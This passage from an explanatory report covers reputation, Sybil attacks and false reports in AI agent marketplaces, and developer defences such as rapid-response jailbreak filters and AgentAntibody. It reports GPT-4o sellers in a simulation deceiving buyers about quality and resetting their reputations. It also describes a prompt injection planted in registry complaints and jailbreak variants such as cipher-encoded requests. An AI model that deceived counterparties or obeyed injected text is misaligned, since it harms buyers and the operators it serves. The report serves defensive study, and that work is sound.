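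Real markets have similar customs. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, and traders of collectible cards who make the newcomer post their card first. Agents could demand a $5 discount on each of a new reseller's first 50 bookings, and pay it no swap fees in the meantime. A new name would then cost $250. But if 1,000 honest resellers entered in a year, they would give up $250,000 between them, and a small firm expecting to sell only 30 rooms might not enter. The operators would get the discounts, though, and the model suggests that dues which benefit somebody waste less than a slow start, where newcomers can make only small deals.

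An entry fee is simpler, but hard to set. Friedman and Resnick note that the best fee will often exclude some poorer honest people and still fail to deter the richest cheats. Exploiters also differ in how much they can take. A $250 fee might stop the hotel reseller, but it wouldn't stop someone who could steal $10,000 under a single name.

### When is a good name worth cashing in?

A seller with a good reputation has something to lose, but people also trust that seller with more money. Lei and colleagues cite a 2010 study of eBay by Cabral and Hortaçsu, which found that negative feedback about sellers rose by 44% before they left the site.

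*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between keeping a good name and cashing it in. An agent that sells a service has a reputation level F, which measures how good its ratings are, and a maturity M, which measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the volume of business customers give the agent in each period. The paper's numerical examples use v = √(F × M), so a perfect score from a handful of customers attracts little business.

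Each period, the agent either serves its customers honestly or cheats them. Leaving aside what it spends on quality, it earns

- (f − cs)v from honest service
- (θ − s)v − k from cheating

The agent's fee is f, and θ is the share of the business it could steal. The stake s, also a share of the business, is a deposit that the agent must lock up and loses if it cheats. Each dollar locked up costs the agent c. An honest agent keeps its reputation, while a cheat pays the reset cost k and, in the main version of the model, starts again with F and M close to zero.

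Suppose the reseller now sells real bookings and could disappear with its customers' money. With the best possible reputation, it would handle $100,000 of bookings a month. It earns a 6% fee and could steal 70%. A new name would cost it $5,000 and bring in $1,000 of bookings a month. The reseller values next month's profit at 90% of this month's, and there is no stake. These are the paper's baseline numbers, converted to dollars. Suppose too that reputations barely change from month to month, the case Gatta and colleagues can solve exactly.

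If the reseller handles $40,000 a month, it earns $2,400 a month in fees, and all its future fees are worth $24,000 today. Stealing would bring in $28,000, less $5,000 for the new name, plus about $540 from the small business it could run afterwards. That total of about $23,540 is less than $24,000, so the reseller stays honest. If it handles $100,000 a month, staying honest is worth $60,000 and stealing is worth about $65,540. The reseller is therefore likely to cheat once it handles more than about $44,600 a month.

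The paper's central result is that a better reputation raises both the value of honesty and the sum that the agent can steal, and the second can grow faster. With slow-changing reputations and no stake, this happens when

θ > f/(1 − δ)

where δ is the weight the agent gives to next period's profit. The right-hand side is the fee on one dollar of business, collected every period for ever. In the example it is 0.06/0.1, or 60 cents, compared with the 70 cents that the reseller could steal. If δ were 95%, it would be $1.20, and a better reputation would make the reseller less inclined to cheat. Good ratings are therefore reassuring only if the seller expects to be around for a long time.

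In the example, cheating also carries a harsh penalty, since the new name never attracts more than $1,000 of business a month, but cheating is still profitable. If the reseller could rebuild its reputation quickly, it would have even less reason to protect the old one.

### How large a stake, and at what cost?

Suppose locking up money costs the reseller 3% a month. Under the paper's formula for slow-changing reputations, a stake of about 8% of its business, or $8,000 at the highest volume, is just enough to keep it honest. Gatta and colleagues also calculate the stake needed to remove any immediate gain from cheating, for an agent that ignores the future:

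s = (θ − f − k/v)/(1 − c)

with v at its highest. This comes to about 61%, or $61,000. A real market would probably need something in between, because new names do recover and some sellers are in a hurry.

A larger stake costs honest sellers more. The 8% stake would cost the reseller $240 a month out of its $6,000 in fees, while the 61% stake would cost it about $1,800. Gatta and colleagues also prove that raising the stake never makes honest agents put more effort into quality, and may make them put in less, because extra business is worth less to them. They therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating. If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger stake can make agents with a lot of business more tempted to cheat. In the slow-changing case, the added temptation never turns an honest agent into a cheat as long as the stake costs less than the fee. The paper leaves open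 what happens when it costs more.

In numerical solutions of the full model, larger stakes and more patient agents generally narrowed the range of reputations at which an agent gained by cheating. The exact formula was almost perfectly accurate when each period's events made up 0.1% of an agent's reputation, but less so as that share rose to 20%.

Cheating was also generally profitable in a narrower range of cases when a cheat had to start again under a new name than when it kept its old name with a worse rating. A seller that keeps its name also keeps its long record, so on Cairn, for example, one terrible rating would barely lower the hotel reseller's score. Once a registry has established that a seller cheated, it should cancel the seller's good record rather than just add a bad rating to it.

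### Do AI sellers use these tricks?

Sellers exploited the rating system unprompted in a market simulation by Lei and colleagues, which shows which of these tricks they favoured. In each of its five runs, ten GPT-4o sellers and ten GPT-4o buyers traded for ten rounds. A high-quality item cost $4 to make and sold for $8, while a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. A seller that passed off a low-quality item as high-quality earned a profit of $6 instead of $4. Sellers could also reset their reputations partway through.

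In every round, the researchers interviewed the sellers and offered them a choice between an exploitative plan and an honest one. The sellers chose to exploit:

- the opening of the market, when buyers know nothing about them, in 43.4% of answers
- the delay before ratings appear, in 16.2%
- the chance to reset a bad reputation, in 63.4%
- the final round, in 100%

These are stated intentions, and the questions were leading. The question put to sellers about resets, for example, described them as already having many bad reviews because of past fraud. But the sellers did reset their reputations, 10.6 times per run on average, and in a comparison of safeguards, about 13% of sales in the market with ratings alone were of low-quality items advertised as good ones.

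The simulation is a weak test of reputation, though, because the buyers could afford everything on offer and bought it all. A bad rating never lost a seller any sales, so the most profitable plan was to cheat every time. The sellers cheated less often than that, but the simulation doesn't show how they would behave if a bad rating lost them customers.

The safeguard was a deposit that sellers could put behind their claims, set at $8 for a claim of high quality. A challenge cost the buyer $1, and a seller caught lying lost $2 on the sale. If buyers challenge a share p of false claims, cheating earns an average of 6 − 8p dollars per sale, which is less than the $4 from an honest sale when p is above a quarter. With deposits available, deceptive sales fell from 45.8 to 14.0 per run, or from about 13% of sales to 3%. Sellers' profits rose by about a third, and buyers' gains nearly doubled.

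The researchers then put the sellers under financial pressure. Deposits cut deceptive sales from 7.4 per run to none when platform fees rose, and from 9.6 to 1.0 when sellers had urgent debts. In a price war, deposits only cut deceptive sales from 9.8 to 8.0. These runs are hard to compare with the earlier ones because the sellers could also message one another, and even without deposits they cheated much less than before.

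### What could tie a name to its owner?

The most direct way to raise k is to check who owns each account. A bank or marketplace can ask for a passport or company registration and refuse anyone it has already excluded. This ties the name to a person or firm that others can sue, so an exploiter would need someone else to register on its behalf. The check has to cover the owner and not just the agent, because one owner can run any number of agents. It takes staff time, reduces privacy, and shuts out people who lack the right documents or have good reasons to stay anonymous.

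Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise called a once-in-a-lifetime identifier. An intermediary checks each person's true identity and issues them only one identifier for each "arena", such as an auction site. The intermediary uses a blind signature, a cryptographic technique that keeps it from learning which identifier it has issued to whom. This is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer never sees. Honest users give up very little, but a cheat who loses an identifier can't get another without borrowing someone else's identity. A wider arena makes a bad record follow a cheat to more places, but it also links activities that an honest person might want to keep separate.

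Web infrastructure firms are working on a weaker kind of identity. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft internet standard by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, describes how a program can sign its requests to websites with a secret key. The website checks the signature against a public key in a published directory. A related draft, *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026), proposes a card on which an agent's publisher states its identity, purpose and keys. A signature binds a request to a key, which makes it hard to impersonate a well-behaved agent. Because signing costs almost nothing, it shuts out hardly anyone, but it also doesn't stop an exploiter from publishing a new key.

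Payment networks add an approval step. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol Specifications* use similar signatures to help merchants recognise agents that Visa has approved. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa vets each agent for trust and reliability before giving it its own key. An exploiter whose agent lost its approval would have to get another agent through the vetting. But this lets Visa decide who can take part, which could shut out hobbyists and small operators. At the launch in October 2025, Visa said that the first specifications applied only to its own network, but that it was working with other organisations on common standards.

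These signatures usually identify the buyer, so they could help a shop like the one Claudius ran recognise an agent that keeps coming back for discounts, but they wouldn't help an agent recognise the hotel reseller.

Deposits put a seller's money at risk without identifying the seller. If the reseller had to deposit $250 and would lose the money when the registry listed it, k would be at least $250. At 5% interest, the deposit would cost an honest reseller only $12.50 a year, compared with $250 for an entry fee or the discounts described above. Deposits shut out sellers with no cash to spare, and a fixed deposit won't deter a seller that holds much more than that in customers' money.

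Somebody also has to decide when a seller forfeits its deposit. Entry fees don't require anyone to make that decision, which Friedman and Resnick see as an advantage. The hotel reseller would forfeit its deposit only if the rules specifically forbade its loop of trades.

Hardware attestation uses a chip that signs a statement about the software running on a machine. Gatta and colleagues list it among the proofs that can supplement an agent's reputation by making cheating harder to do or easier to detect. It could reveal that a seller had replaced an honest program with a dishonest one. But it doesn't show who owns the machine, and an exploiter may be able to rent another. The hotel reseller could also prove that it was running the program it claimed to run, even if that program was the money pump. Requiring attestation would also shut out anyone whose computers lack a suitable chip.

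### Limiting the loss instead

By October 2026, blockchain-based markets had over 550,000 registered agent identities, and many let anyone create more. In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) accept that identities there will stay easy to create, and they limit how much money honest agents can have at risk.

In this system, each agent gives others a limited amount of trust, measured in dollars. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust with enough unused capacity connects the buyer to the seller. The payment reserves that capacity. Good or neutral feedback releases it, while bad feedback uses it up permanently. If honest agents have extended trust to an exploiter's group of names through only two links, worth $10 each, they can have at most $20 at risk with the whole group at any time, even if the exploiter creates thousands more names. The limit held in tests with up to 10,000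 fake identities.

Approving a typical payment costs 4 to 21 cents, which is trivial for a $220 booking but up to about a fifth of a $1 swap fee. A new seller must also pay to get its first link from one of a set of founding agents, which are assumed to be honest.

The limit also depends on victims noticing their losses. If an agent gives the hotel reseller good feedback after every swap, the same capacity becomes available again, and the reseller can keep collecting small fees without exceeding the limit.

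## How can false reports corrupt a shared registry?

Because new names are easy to get, the hotel reseller can use them to file reports as well as to escape reports about itself. The earlier calculations assumed that every report was true and that a single one ended the reseller's dealings. Under that rule, anyone could shut an honest hotel out of the market by filing one false report.

Requiring several reports before a registry lists anyone hinders honest victims more than liars. If a listing takes three reports, and 2% of successful cheats are reported, the reseller can expect 150 successes and $750 before agents refuse it, up from $250 when one report is enough. A liar with three free accounts can still get a rival listed within minutes.

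### What might a liar want?

A booking firm losing customers to a cheaper rival could accuse the rival of swaps that never happened. The reseller could use its own accounts to give itself hundreds of top ratings, so that a genuine complaint would barely move its score.

An exploiter can also make true reports useless by adding enough false ones. Suppose a blacklist names 20 parties, all real exploiters. In the blocklist example, an honest swap earns $20 and a cheat causes a $5 loss, so an agent should refuse a listed party only if it is more than 80% likely to cheat. Adding six honest firms to the list would cut the share of real exploiters to 77%, and operators would do better to ignore it. If a cheat could steal $500, the exploiter would need to add just over 500 false entries.

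Even a single report can do harm if its text contains a prompt injection. The reseller could reply to a complaint by writing that the registry has cleared it and that agents should approve its offers without further checks. *ERC-8004* (Ferrão, 2026), a draft set of rules for agents that read public registries, proposes labelling such text with its origin so that the agent can treat it as untrusted. The label helps only if the model acts on it. Giving the agent only a number and a code for the type of complaint would be safer, but then the agent couldn't learn about a new trick from somebody's description.

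### The Sybil attack

One party can easily produce fake complaints, praise and noise if it can run many identities and make them look independent. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) examines networks that use redundancy to protect themselves from faulty or hostile computers. Asking five computers the same question doesn't protect a network if one attacker controls all five.

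Douceur showed that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, these attacks are always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions. One such assumption is that everyone has similar resources. A network could make all its members solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that an ordinary computer could pass as only one member. But someone with a hundred times the computing power could still pass as a hundred members.

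According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, certification by a trusted authority is the only approach that could eliminate Sybil attacks completely. In practice, the authority has to check people manually or in person, and find and cancel lost or stolen identities. Cifas, the UK fraud database, avoids much of this work by accepting reports only from its member organisations, whereas an open registry accepts them from anyone.

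### An open registry for agents

The best-measured open registry for agents follows a standard called *ERC-8004*, whose first draft De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published in August 2025. The standard uses blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly. An Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file describing its services, and a Reputation Registry holds customer feedback. The standard also includes a Validation Registry for independent checks of agents' work, but nobody had launched one on the main networks by May 2026.

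Under the first draft of the standard, an agent had to authorise each customer before that customer could rate it. Ethereum, the blockchain community that maintains the standard, kept this rule in a later draft but conceded that Sybil attacks would still be possible. A seller could authorise its own accounts, and an agent that exploited customers could try to avoid authorising them. Contributors to *ERC-8004*, a discussion thread about the standard, wanted to drop the rule because they thought it discouraged feedback without improving it.

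In the version that went live in January 2026, any account can rate any agent except its own, and an owner can get around that restriction by opening another account. The contract also accepts almost any number as a rating, because the designers wanted it to hold measurements such as response times. They left others to decide which reviewers and ratings to count. For example, Quicknode (2026), which runs a website for browsing the registry, calculates its scores only from values between 0 and 100 whose labels suggest a rating.

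### What did the registry contain?

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and 155,300 feedback records:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file listing a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
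| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Median cost of a feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Feedback from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most of the registered agents had little more than a name. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a file. The same stock description of a trading agent appeared in 49,187 registrations, almost all of them on BNB Smart Chain.

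The flagged reviews affected scores differently across networks. Xiong and colleagues compared scores with and without the flagged reviews for agents that also had other reviews. On Ethereum, the flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points, and by almost 16 points for agents that listed a service. That looks like paid or self-written praise for the agents that customers were most likely to choose. But on BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reviews lowered the median score by about 9 points, and on Base they hardly changed it.

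Even honest feedback could produce a meaningless score if an agent averaged values with different units or scales. Of the 764 values above 100 on Base, 730 were revenue figures, typically in the hundreds or thousands of dollars. Some reviewers on Ethereum used the same label for ratings out of 5 and ratings out of 100.

The study doesn't show that false ratings cost anyone money. On Base, the median agent with a traceable payment had received only 70 cents, so there was not yet much money at stake.

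### How sure is the Sybil count?

Xiong and colleagues identified likely Sybils by tracing where each reviewer's first funds came from. A new blockchain account needs a small balance to pay transaction fees, and the ledger shows who supplied it. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, the researchers put B and C in the same group. They also grouped reviewers on different blockchains if one account had funded them. They left out reviewers whose first funds came from an automated contract, because many unrelated people may use the same contract.

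A shared source of funds is good evidence of common control but doesn't prove it. A company that gives new users a few cents could make strangers look like one group, and a careful attacker could escape the test by funding each account from a different source. The percentages therefore measure the share of reviewers who look coordinated, and the true share of Sybils could be higher or lower.

The reviewers' behaviour makes the largest groups look more suspicious. On BNB Smart Chain, one group of 20 reviewers wrote 21,863 records, about three-quarters of the network's feedback, and 73% of the group's scores were exactly 70. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 never made another transaction. This is clearly automation, but automated reviewers aren't necessarily dishonest, since somebody could use several accounts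 to run genuine tests.

Of the 770 records on Base that claimed a proof of payment, 713 came from flagged reviewers. Yet 669 of the 770 cited a payment that appears on the blockchain, so at least 600 of the flagged records must have cited a real payment. Either somebody was paying their own agents, or some of the flagged reviewers were genuine customers.

### What does it cost to outvote 100 honest reviews?

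Suppose 100 honest customers have given an exploiter an average rating of 20 out of 100, and agents will deal only with sellers that score at least 90. If the registry takes a simple average, the number of fake top ratings the exploiter needs is

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

where n is the number of honest ratings, m is their average and τ is the target. That comes to 100 × 70/10, or 700. To drag an honest rival down from 95 to 50, a liar needs only 90 ratings of 0.

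A registry could use the median instead, meaning the middle rating, which a few extreme values can't shift very far. But 101 fake ratings would outnumber the 100 honest ones and determine the median completely. At the median fees that Xiong and colleagues measured, the attacks would cost:

| Attack on 100 honest reviews | Fake ratings | Base | BNB Smart Chain | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an exploiter from 20 to 90 | 700 | $1.89 | $2.94 | $38.50 |
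| Lower a rival from 95 to 50 | 90 | $0.24 | $0.38 | $4.95 |
| Control the median | 101 | $0.27 | $0.42 | $5.56 |

If the reader accepts values outside the 0–100 range, a single rating can determine an agent's average. A score of 7,090, which costs about a quarter of a cent to submit on Base, would lift the exploiter's average to 90. Xiong and colleagues calculate that one rating of about −155,000 would reduce the most-reviewed agent in their data from 99.9 to 0, despite its 1,552 existing ratings.

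The table leaves out the cost of setting up separate accounts. A liar may not need them, because the registry lets one account rate the same agent repeatedly, and one reviewer on Base did so 1,181 times. If readers counted only one rating per account, the liar would need 700 accounts. Many of the 80 accounts on Base had made eight transactions before their first rating, perhaps to look established. If each of those transactions cost as much as a rating, making eight from each of the 700 accounts would bring the total on Base to about $17.

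An honest majority therefore doesn't protect a registry where identities are almost free. Suppose the hotel reseller can earn another $250 each time it clears its name. On Base, $250 would buy about 92,600 fake ratings, so more than 92,000 honest customers would have to rate the reseller before outvoting them became unprofitable. If each reviewer's identity cost $20, a dozen honest customers would be enough. Cairn, the agent registry described earlier, worked well in simulations until there were nearly as many liars as honest raters, but in an open market someone could create that many fake raters for a few dollars.

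### Spreading trust from known parties

A registry can start from a few parties it already trusts and give more weight to reviewers those parties trust. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina described the classic method, EigenTrust, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where anonymous users were spreading fake files. It gives each participant a single trust value based on the files they have supplied.

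Each participant divides one unit of trust among those who have served it well. Let cⱼᵢ be the share that participant j gives to i. The trust value of i is then

tᵢ = (1 − a)Σⱼcⱼᵢtⱼ + apᵢ

The sum combines every party's opinion of i, weighted by how trusted that party is across the network. The last term returns a fraction a of all trust to the founding parties, divided according to the weights pᵢ. A computer starts with any values that add up to 1 and applies the formula repeatedly until they stop changing.

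This prevents Sybils from creating trust by praising one another. Suppose that a group of Sybils gives trust only to its own members, and that honest participants give the group a share e of theirs. If x is the group's share of all trust, then x = (1 − a)[x + e(1 − x)], and so

x = (1 − a)e/[a + (1 − a)e]

With a at 20% and e at 1%, the group gets 3.8% of the trust, whether it has ten members or ten million.

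The group can still try to raise e. If honest participants gave the group 10% of their trust, its share would rise to 29%. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues note that EigenTrust works very well against three natural attacks by groups but poorly against one that combines two kinds of malicious participant. For example, some members could earn trust by dealing honestly, then use that trust to vouch for those who cheat.

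The hotel reseller wouldn't even need accomplices, because victims who hadn't noticed a loss would give it their trust themselves.

The choice of founding parties also matters, because honest newcomers have no influence until a trusted party deals with them. Trusted names can also change owners, and under a separate draft Ethereum standard for trust records, the new owner inherits the trust others have placed in the name. The draft recommends short expiry dates to limit the damage.

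### Requiring proof of payment

Reviews would cost more to fake if the registry accepted them only from paying customers. ERC-8004 has an optional field for a proof of payment, but the contract doesn't check it. At least 98.7% of the feedback on each network included neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the kind of payment agents typically use there.

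Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring each review to cite a payment or task that the registry can verify. That would be difficult at present because 668 of the 669 payments cited in reviews on Base went into one marketplace's shared escrow account, so the payments alone didn't show which agent had earned the money.

Even a perfect check for proof of payment would do little to stop false praise, because an exploiter can buy from itself. If the reseller uses one account to book a $220 room from another, it gets the $220 back and pays only the transaction fee. A 5% marketplace commission would raise the cost to $11 per review, or $7,700 for the 700 reviews in the example. Proof of payment protects better against false complaints. To post 90 bad reviews of a rival hotel, a liar would have to pay the hotel $19,800 for bookings, although the liar could use some of the rooms or cancel for a refund.

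### Rewarding agreement and punishing lies

Some economists have proposed paying reviewers when their reports agree with other people's. If a seller has cheated you, it has probably cheated others too, so a complaint is more likely than praise to match the next report. Such payments can encourage honesty even when nobody can check the facts. But reviewers can also get paid by all giving the same answer regardless of what happened.

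Sybils can easily corrupt a shared registry that rewards agreement. Suppose the registry pays $1 whenever a review matches another that it picks at random. If 100 honest customers have reviewed a reseller and the reseller adds 300 fake positive reviews, each fake has about a 75% chance of being compared with another fake. The reseller would earn about $225 from the registry for its fake reviews. The scheme would also penalize the first operator to discover the money pump, because its complaint would contradict many earlier reviews from satisfied customers.

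Punishing false reports gives liars a reason to stop, and they can't avoid the penalty by creating extra identities. In another *ERC-8004* discussion, a contributor suggested that anyone reporting a bad agent should post a bond, and that others should have time to challenge the report. Suppose a false report is worth G to a liar and the registry exposes it with probability r. A bond of B deters the lie when rB > (1 − r)G. If the lie is worth $100 and the registry catches half of all lies, the bond must be more than $100.

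Requiring a bond would also deter many honest victims. If a true report has a 10% chance of losing a dispute, a victim who posts a $100 bond to file it loses $10 on average. Someone who lost only $5 would have little reason to report it. Somebody also has to judge the disputes. If anonymous judges decide them by vote, the liar can create fake judges too, unless judges must also put money at stake.

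### Limiting what a good score can buy

AgentValve, the payment system described in the previous section, limits how much money agents can have at risk, no matter how many positive reports a seller collects. Zhang and colleagues tested it against policies that allowed larger payments as positive reports accumulated. Those policies put 10,000 times as much money at risk with 10,000 fake identities as with one, while AgentValve's limit stayed the same.

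False complaints can still do damage, because bad feedback permanently uses up some of the trust connecting honest agents. A malicious buyer could keep complaining until honest sellers can no longer receive payments. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if a payment can pass through at most H links, each dollar that attackers pay honest agents can destroy at most H − 1 dollars of trust between them. With 16 links, a test designed to be as harmful as possible reached the full $15 per dollar. The calculation ignores refunds, which may let attackers recover some of their money.

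AgentValve can also block honest payments. The researchers built a network of 1,055 agents from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 sample payments. Even with generous limits on the length and number of routes, only half went through, and 44% failed because the agents hadn't extended enough trust to one another for any route to work. A denser artificial network accepted nearly every payment, so AgentValve should become more useful as a market matures, but a young market would need some other protection.

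Total losses can also keep growing when victims stay silent. If a buyer gives no feedback before the deadline, the system treats the result as neutral and makes the trust available again. If the victim notices the fraud only after the deadline, the exploiter may already have used that trust to repeat it.

### Fabricated threat intelligence

A false report can describe an attack that never happened. In 2021, Priyanka Ranade and colleagues at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, trained the language model GPT-2 to write fake threat intelligence. Professional threat hunters were about as likely to believe the fakes as the genuine reports. Today's models write much better than GPT-2, so fluent writing and plausible technical detail are no longer evidence that a report is real.

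*ERC-8259*, a draft proposal for a registry of threats from AI agents, names false threat reports and Sybil identities among its main risks. Remedies under discussion include requiring several parties to approve important changes, fining those who misbehave, and limiting how quickly records can change, though this limit would delay true warnings as well as false ones.

Requiring a second source would also discard many true reports, because threat feeds overlap so little. Even when there is a second source, it may have copied the first.

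But an operator can sometimes test a reported trick without knowing who reported it. If the report describes a chain of three hotel swaps that would cost an agent $3, the operator can offer those swaps to a copy of its own agent without using real money. If the copy ends up back in room A with $3 less, the weakness is real, even if the report came from a liar. The test can't show whether the hotel reseller, or anyone else named in the report, has ever used the trick.

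## What can a developer learn from all its deployments, and tell its rivals?

An operator that reproduces a trick on a copy of its own agent can protect only the agents it runs, but the developer of the underlying model can protect every customer's agents, including those whose operators have never heard of the trick.

### From one incident to every copy

Suppose a developer's monitoring software finds the hotel reseller's loops in several customers' logs. Staff first have to confirm that the agents lost money and that the travellers weren't just changing their plans. The developer can then quickly add a warning to the agents' instructions or a filter that checks messages before the main model acts on them. The filter is a separate program, often a smaller model. Retraining the main model takes more work but may remove the flaw itself. Before releasing any of these changes, the developer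 has to test that it stops the trick without disrupting ordinary trades.

All this could take weeks. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), an incident-reporting scheme that technology companies proposed in August 2026. Members would have four business days to file a first confidential report, 30 days to publish preliminary findings and 90 days to report on their remedy. Developers may work faster or slower than these proposed deadlines. If a correction took 90 days, the reseller would collect $45,000 in the meantime, at 100 laps a day and $5 a lap.

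Adding the reseller to a blacklist could be much faster than correcting the flaw, but the reseller could return under a new name. Correcting the flaw stops the trick whatever name the reseller uses, and also stops anyone who has copied it.

A bad correction reaches every copy too. Suppose the developer's customers make a total of 10,000 honest swaps a day, each worth $20 to an operator. If a new filter wrongly refuses 1% of these, the operators lose $2,000 a day to stop a reseller that was taking $500. The filter is worth having only if it refuses fewer than one honest swap in 400. The developer could find such a mistake more cheaply by first releasing the filter to a small share of the agents.

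*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) warns that teaching a filter about a new threat can also make it worse at detecting old ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Retraining the filter on all the data, old and new, would avoid this but would take too much computing power to be practical.

### How much can one example teach?

Researchers began studying how to repair defences quickly because of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give harmful help its developer trained it to refuse. By 2024, attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of their release. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Rapid Response* that developers learn to block whole classes of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples, rather than keep looking for a perfect defence.

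The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak on GPT-4o and two smaller models, each protected by a filter. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind. Another language model then made 1,000 attempts per example to write variants that asked for different harmful things in the same style, and the researchers trained the filter on the results and on harmless requests. The success rate of new jailbreaks of the same kinds fell by a factor of more than 240. For altered versions, such as a request in Morse code when the example had used a simpler cipher, it fell by a factor of more than 15. The filter refused only slightly more harmless requests than before.

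Without the variants, jailbreaks got past the trained filter about 12% of the time, compared with 1.3% with the full set. Peng and colleagues also had a model write text-matching rules, which worked well against repeats of the same attack but much less well against altered versions.

A developer could try the same method on money pumps. From one report, it could generate hundreds of variants with different goods, fees and sequences of trades. It could check each variant automatically by testing whether the agent ended up with the same goods it started with and less money. The hotel reseller is the kind of case where Peng and colleagues expect rapid response to work best, because each failure does little harm and an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to do serious damage.

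But they also assumed that the developer could recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards. A reviewer can usually do this by reading the model's answer, whereas each of the reseller's swaps looks fine by itself. So the method could help a developer correct a money pump sooner after finding it, but somebody would still have to find the first one.

Developers have since adopted parts of this approach. In May 2025, Anthropic listed rapid response in its plan for preventing serious misuse of its models, alongside filters, monitoring after the event, threat intelligence and rewards for people who report flaws. Government testers in the United States and Britain have also found weaknesses, and Anthropic used their findings to improve its filters. Anthropic says the filters for Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, may change as it learns how they behave in real use.

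Later research has looked at how to keep updating a filter. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter that learned to block ten kinds of attack in turn. After full training on each kind, it blocked every test example of that kind. When training stopped early, it blocked only 86% of attacks written in Base64, a way of encoding text, and 92% of those in Zulu. The researchers tested each kind of attack just after the filter had learned it, so these scores don't show whether it could still block the earlier kinds.

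*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a filter whose developers retrain it on failures they find in live traffic with little human checking. The paper points out that systems which learn only from unusual-looking messages can miss harmful ones that look ordinary. For example, such systems would probably miss a polite offer to change a hotel booking for $1.

### AgentAntibody

An agent's defences can also improve without any change to the model. *AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a lasting library of attacks to consult before acting, particularly prompt injections that seem to fit the user's request. For example, a user might ask an agent to handle requests for a report, and an outsider might then ask for a copy. Sending it looks like part of the job, even though the user wanted the agent to ask before sharing anything outside the company.

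If the user marks the action as harmful, a language model writes a record of the attack, which the researchers call an antibody. The record describes what the message tried to make the agent do, how it did so, and how the action related to the user's goal. It also contains conditions, exceptions and a response. When new text arrives, a model scores its similarity to the three descriptions as i, m and g, each from 0 to 1. The system then calculates

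C = G(i + m + g)/3

where G is the share of the record's conditions that hold, or 0 if any exception applies. If the scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 and all the conditions hold, C is 0.8. When C reaches the record's threshold, the agent uses the stored response, which might be to remove the suspicious text, block one recipient or ask the user. If the user says that the agent blocked something harmless, the system can add an exception or raise the threshold.

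The records leave out names, account numbers and web addresses, so an attacker can't escape them by changing its name.

Weng and colleagues tested nine agents that did jobs such as handling documents and making payments, using four models. Each agent started with an empty library of records and faced 80 attacks. Averaged over three sets of tests, the cumulative share of attacks that succeeded fell from 35.0% after the first five to 6.1% after all 80. By then, the average library held only 2.44 records, and agents had reused existing records in about 90% of encounters.

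This worked because the records described attacks in general terms. In one set of tests, every new attack succeeded when the system stored the exact wording of past attacks, compared with 2.5% for the full system. How agents responded mattered just as much. Agents that abandoned the whole task after recognising an attack completed 21% of their users' tasks instead of 99%.

Each library belongs to one user, since one person may forbid what another wants. A developer therefore couldn't safely give every agent everything that one user's agent had learned. The researchers tested a small starter library, which experienced users wrote from general security knowledge without seeing the attacks. After 80 attacks, it had reduced the share that succeeded to 2.0%. But in the hardest set of tests, agents under attack completed fewer of their users' tasks with the starter library than without it, whichever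 model they ran on.

*Agent-Native Immune System* (2026) proposes a system that would pass protection learned by one agent to all its peers. It would need to separate attacks that nobody wants from actions that only some users forbid, such as paying more than $200 for a room. The loop of hotel swaps is probably an attack, because hardly anyone wants to pay $3 to end up in the same room.

AgentAntibody wouldn't stop the hotel reseller at first, because it needs a user to mark an action as harmful before it can create a new record. After an operator found and marked the loop, the agent might recognise the trick in later episodes if it could see the booking's history.

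### What do developers tell one another?

The main channel between developers is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are now members too. In March 2025, all the members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about three subjects, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out:

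- flaws in models, including jailbreaks and ways of corrupting training data
- attempts to break into models or manipulate them, including who might be responsible
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make biological weapons

The Forum has also told researchers at member companies about lessons from one another's publications, including OpenAI's threat intelligence reports and several jailbreaks Anthropic had found.

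In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, and that this had helped them make their models safer. It didn't say how many reports they had exchanged, how quickly they had acted on them or which flaws they had corrected, so it is hard to tell whether they exchange warnings daily or only occasionally.

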